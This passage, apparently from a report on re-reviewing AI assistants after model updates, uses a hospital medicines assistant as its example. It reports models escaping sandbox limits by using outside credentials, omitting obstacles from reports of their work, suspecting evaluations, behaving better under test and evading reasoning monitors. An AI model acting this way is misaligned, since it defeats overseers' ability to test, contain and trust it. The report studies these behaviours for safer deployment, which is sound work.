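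The audit also included four small probes. One found differences between services offering DeepSeek V3, and another found differences between languages within a single deployment. A third examined replies that steer the user towards something safer without refusing, which a test that only counts refusals would miss. The last repeated requests over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. Behaviour still varied, but the audit could not establish the cause. Rounding can change an answer even at a temperature of zero, so a change over 30 days doesn't prove that anyone updated the model. The language result is the most practical one for a deployer, because it shows that a review in English is weak evidence about answers in Polish.

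Changing hosts can also matter when the model's name stays the same. *The name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two routes to a model that reported the same version on both. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the logged prompt, while no refusal on the other route did. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer may have inserted it, and a customer cannot tell which.

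The same model can also come with different protections depending on the provider. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Azure by default applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not. A deployer that moves from Azure to OpenAI's API would keep the model but lose filters that its safety review may have relied on.

Replicate, one of the seven hosts, already offers a partial remedy. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, a kind of checksum, and keeps old versions available. A reviewer who records the hash can later request that exact version. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other company in their sample. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version the hash identifies, and the hash would not reveal a change outside the package, such as a new filter in front of it. Closed models could have hashes too, but their providers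 would have to publish them.

Contract terms may prevent outsiders from running their own tests. Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, either directly, as Cohere does, or through clauses about competing products that could extend to it. A deployer checking its own assistant is an unlikely target of these restrictions, but it should read the terms before publishing a comparison.

### A successor can be safer in some ways and worse in others

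The providers' own comparisons don't support the assumption that a newer model is at least as safe as the one it replaces, so a deployer can't rely on the old review as a minimum.

Some upgrades improve several things at once. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model handled difficult requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones.

The next version's results were more mixed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its users and developers intend. It took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, greatly reduce these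 omissions, but a deployer that uses the API would have to write and test its own. The medicines assistant would make the equivalent mistake if it answered from memory without mentioning that its search had failed to find the leaflet.

An outside test found a larger lapse before release. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra, some with OpenAI's separate safety filters switched off. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early version without those filters rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. Earlier models tested the same way, such as GPT-6 Astra, had shown such refusals. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. With the full production safeguards on, every version refused every request.

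Anyone who had tested only the complete product would have seen no change, although one of its two layers of protection had almost disappeared. A deployer can't switch off a provider's filters to check the layer beneath, but it can and should switch off its own when testing, because a strong filter may hide that the model's own protection has become weaker.

Anthropic's results also got worse with one release and better with another. Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 as slightly less aligned than the earlier Mythos Preview, though better aligned than most other Claude models. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, improved sharply on one important measure. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the results of tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can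 reach.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

A deployer would gain a great deal on this measure by moving to Mythos 5.2 from Mythos 5, but almost nothing by moving to it from Opus 5.5.

Most assistants use less powerful models than these, which show the same mix of improvements and regressions. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 invented fewer facts than Sonnet 4.6, flattered users less and resisted misuse better. But it was slightly easier to push into bad behavior with a harmful system prompt or by writing the start of its answer for it, and slightly more likely to discourage or lecture the user.

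How much these regressions matter depends on the assistant. The medicines team writes its own system prompt, so it faces little risk from a harmful one. The lecturing could do more damage, because a patient who is lectured after admitting to a missed dose may not ask again. A provider's overall verdict on a model can't account for how much each regression matters to a particular assistant.

### When the model suspects a test

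These comparisons assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use, and that assumption is getting weaker. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in a British government test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic also found that the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes similar findings from OpenAI's system card. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

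An invented example shows how this can reverse a comparison. Suppose the incumbent acts unsafely in 4% of scenarios, whether or not it suspects a test. The candidate does so in 1% of scenarios when it suspects a test and in 6% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of the scenarios, its measured rate is

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 6% = 1.2%

In ordinary use, where nothing indicates a test, the candidate would act unsafely 6% of the time, compared with 4% for the incumbent, even though it appears more than three times as safe in testing.

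Looking only at the scenarios in which the model doesn't suspect a test is not much help. That would leave 20 of the 500 scenarios, and a model with a 6% failure rate has a 29% chance of passing all 20. The sorting would also be unreliable, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always say when it was aware of being tested.

Suspicion alone is not evidence of bad behaviour, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it would otherwise. But if a new model shows less unsafe behaviour and more suspicion, it may be safer, or it may be behaving better because it suspects a test, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, another LessWrong post, makes this argument about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had called its most aligned model. The post's reasons are good grounds for treating the improvement as unproven, but much weaker grounds for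 thinking that Astra is less safe than its predecessor.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the alignment section to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Because system cards can change after publication, deployers have reason to save a dated copy of any they rely on.

More realistic tests should be harder for a model to distinguish from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue that most evaluations before release provide limited evidence about what will happen afterwards. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they try to predict it by simulating deployment. OpenAI applied a simulation of this kind to GPT-6 Astra, using traffic from its internal use of Codex.

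Deployers can more easily make a test look like ordinary use because they have queries from real users. The medicines team's queries came from this source, and the team should send them with the normal system prompt and no mention of a test. A model with access to a sudden run of 100 overdose questions from one account may treat them as unusual, so each question should go in a separate conversation.

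### What the law requires after a change

Three sets of rules come up often in discussions of when a change needs a new review. They bind different organisations.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Change that matters | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rules on medical devices | Manufacturers of devices, including some software | One that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an authorised plan covers it | New submission to the FDA |
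| EU AI Act | Whoever supplies a high-risk AI system under its own name | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose | New conformity assessment |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | A new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version | Published transparency report |

The table is based on the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024 and California's SB 53 as enacted in 2025. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties for high-risk systems, so a deployer needs to check which dates and wording now apply.

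US medical device rules have the most developed answer to repeated updates. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) summarises the FDA's guidance on what the plan covers: the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. A plan might allow a newer model snapshot that meets a fixed non-inferiority margin on a fixed test. It could hardly cover a silent update by the model's provider, because the manufacturer can't validate a change it doesn't know about.

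The EU AI Act uses "provider" and "deployer" differently from this report. An organisation that builds an assistant on a rented model and offers it under its own name is normally the assistant's provider under the Act, even though another company supplies the model. If the assistant counts as high-risk, that organisation must get a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Someone who substantially modifies another company's high-risk system can also take over the provider's duties under Article 25.

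For general-purpose models, the Commission's guidelines include a threshold based on the computing power used for a modification. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this threshold mainly concerns further training. A new filter or routing policy uses almost no training computation, even if it changes the answers a lot.

SB 53 places duties on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but not on the organisations that rent their models. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to require a new report, so each sets its own threshold. The law also deals mainly with catastrophic risks, which would not include a model becoming slightly less accurate about drug doses.

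The medicines assistant's purpose mainly determines whether the first two sets of rules apply to it. An assistant that finds passages in leaflets may fall outside both, while one that calculates a particular patient's dose could be a medical device. In either case, it is sensible to follow Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad's advice for clinical laboratories, which is to record the exact model and version, reassess performance after any substantive update, and test again if the local data or workflow changes, even if the model hasn't.

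### A hospital's own monitor

Legal duties and system cards both depend on someone knowing about the change. Hospital laboratories have long caught unknown changes in an analyser by regularly running a control sample with a known value through it.

Harada (2026), in *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel*, adapts this to chatbots. Harada prompts the model to imagine two things as solid objects of the same size and choose the harder one. Some of the things are real materials, from marshmallow to steel, and others are ideas that come up in sensitive conversations, such as death and kindness. A Bradley–Terry model, which Wiese used for graders' choices, turns the answers into a scale on which marshmallow is 0 and steel is 100. The materials are the control samples because their order is roughly known in advance.

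Harada ran 190 comparisons on ChatGPT 5.4 in a single session, and all 64 repeated pairs gave the same winner. Changing the language or tone of the surrounding prompt altered none of 36 pairs, while a broader change to the prompt reversed three. A model on a local computer gave the same winner for only 58 of the 64 repeated pairs and ranked a sheet of polycarbonate above steel, which would prompt a hospital to investigate.

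The study did not test whether the panel can detect an update. Harada describes it as a feasibility study and acknowledges that hardness has not been shown to relate to clinical safety. The study's data give another reason for caution, because an earlier pilot had placed the same five ideas on a hardness scale.

| Idea | Earlier pilot | Main run |
|---|---|---|
| Life | 25 | 6 |
| Kindness | 1 | 14 |
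| Silence | 50 | 21 |
| Justice | 64 | 76 |
| Death | 80 | 87 |

The score for silence moved by 29 points, and life and kindness swapped places in the ranking. Differences in the prompt, the comparison items or the model could explain these changes, which Harada does not discuss. A hospital that saw the same shift after an update would probably meet to discuss it. Perfect agreement within one session is therefore a poor guide to how much the scale moves between sessions, so this panel, like any set of probes, needs a baseline measured over several days.

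A panel with clinical content would be easier to interpret. Harada suggests scales such as urgency or stigma for later versions. The medicines team could ask which needs a faster response, a message about a double dose of a heart drug or one about a missed vitamin. If pharmacists agreed on the answers beforehand, a reversal would be an error as well as a sign that something had changed.

### Should changes trigger disclosure?

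Deployers would need less detective work if providers had to disclose changes. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace vague legal terms such as "material change":

- A capability trigger requires a full re-evaluation if benchmark scores move beyond a threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous ability appears.
- A drift trigger requires updated documentation if answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated limit.
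- A component trigger requires disclosure within a fixed period if the provider changes its system prompt, filters, search, routing, tools, tokenizer or reasoning budget.

The component trigger most clearly helps deployers. With even a one-line notice that a filter had changed, they would know when to rerun their tests, and the notice would help explain a drop in quality the next day. The trigger would have covered the system-prompt change in OpenAI's sycophancy episode. Aviation and medicine already have rules of this kind for changes to approved products.

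The proposal also has drawbacks. Providers would face more paperwork and audits. A large provider may adjust its routing so often that nobody reads the log. If the test set is fixed, companies could focus on performing well on it and neglect other behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall hope to limit this with changing or secret questions. They call their numerical thresholds illustrative and leave open who would decide which behaviour matters.

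The most serious objection is that waiting for a review could delay safety fixes. Suppose users discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, and the provider adds a filter to block it. The filter deliberately changes what the assistant refuses, so it could set off the capability trigger. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days from first access to final report. If the provider had to wait that long, people could keep using the jailbreak. Detailed public notice of the fix could also show attackers where to look for weaknesses.

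The proposal has no separate route for urgent fixes, but one would be easy to add. The provider could release the fix at once, disclose within a few days that a filter had changed, and re-evaluate afterwards. It should not skip that last step, because a filter written in a hurry can block people with legitimate questions.

Retesting ordinary updates is already feasible. On 7 October 2026, 15 days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI published new safety evaluations for an update to both models (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). The evaluations cover jailbreaks, health, hallucinations and alignment, among other subjects. Smaller providers would find this harder to afford, and that is a reason to reserve full re-evaluation for large changes.

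### Full, partial or no re-review

Without such rules, the deployer has to set its own triggers. The medicines team could use these.

| Re-review | When | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Full | New snapshot, successor or redirected name; new purpose, user group or power to act; confirmed drift with no known cause | Repeat every safety test, read the new system card, and get approval from someone outside the development team |
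| Partial | Same snapshot, but a new prompt, document collection, filter, effort setting or host, or an announced change in serving | Rerun the tests that the change could affect, plus all the critical queries |
| None | A change that cannot affect what the model receives or what the user sees in an answer, such as a new price | Record the change and its date |

If a change fits two rows, the stricter one applies. An urgent safety fix, or a switch back to a model that has already passed, can go live immediately but needs a partial re-review within a week.

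A partial re-review becomes a full one if a critical query newly fails or if too many outcomes change. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures changed outcomes as the share of requests for which the kind of outcome differs, for example when the system declines a question or passes it to a person instead of answering. If a new filter changes the outcome for 12 of 300 safety queries (4%), and two runs of the old system differ on 2%, some of the 12 changes are probably noise. A pharmacist should still read all 12, because sending more questions to a person has very different consequences from sending fewer. The measure can't detect a wrong dose if the system still answers, so the team also has to mark the content of the answers. *RADE* also recommends using a fresh set of queries alongside the permanent one, which helps to catch problems that nobody had thought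 of at the first review.

The review should also expire, because the team can't verify that the provider is still serving the system the team reviewed. A full re-review every 12 months, with regular probes in between, is reasonable even if nobody has reported a change.

Moving from model A to model B requires a full re-review. Even if B gives no unsafe answers to the 100 overdose questions, its true rate of unsafe answers could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The assistant gets about 1,000 overdose questions a month, so B could still give about 30 unsafe answers a month. Testing 300 different questions without a failure would lower that upper limit to about ten. Pharmacists should therefore keep checking a sample of live overdose answers after B passes.
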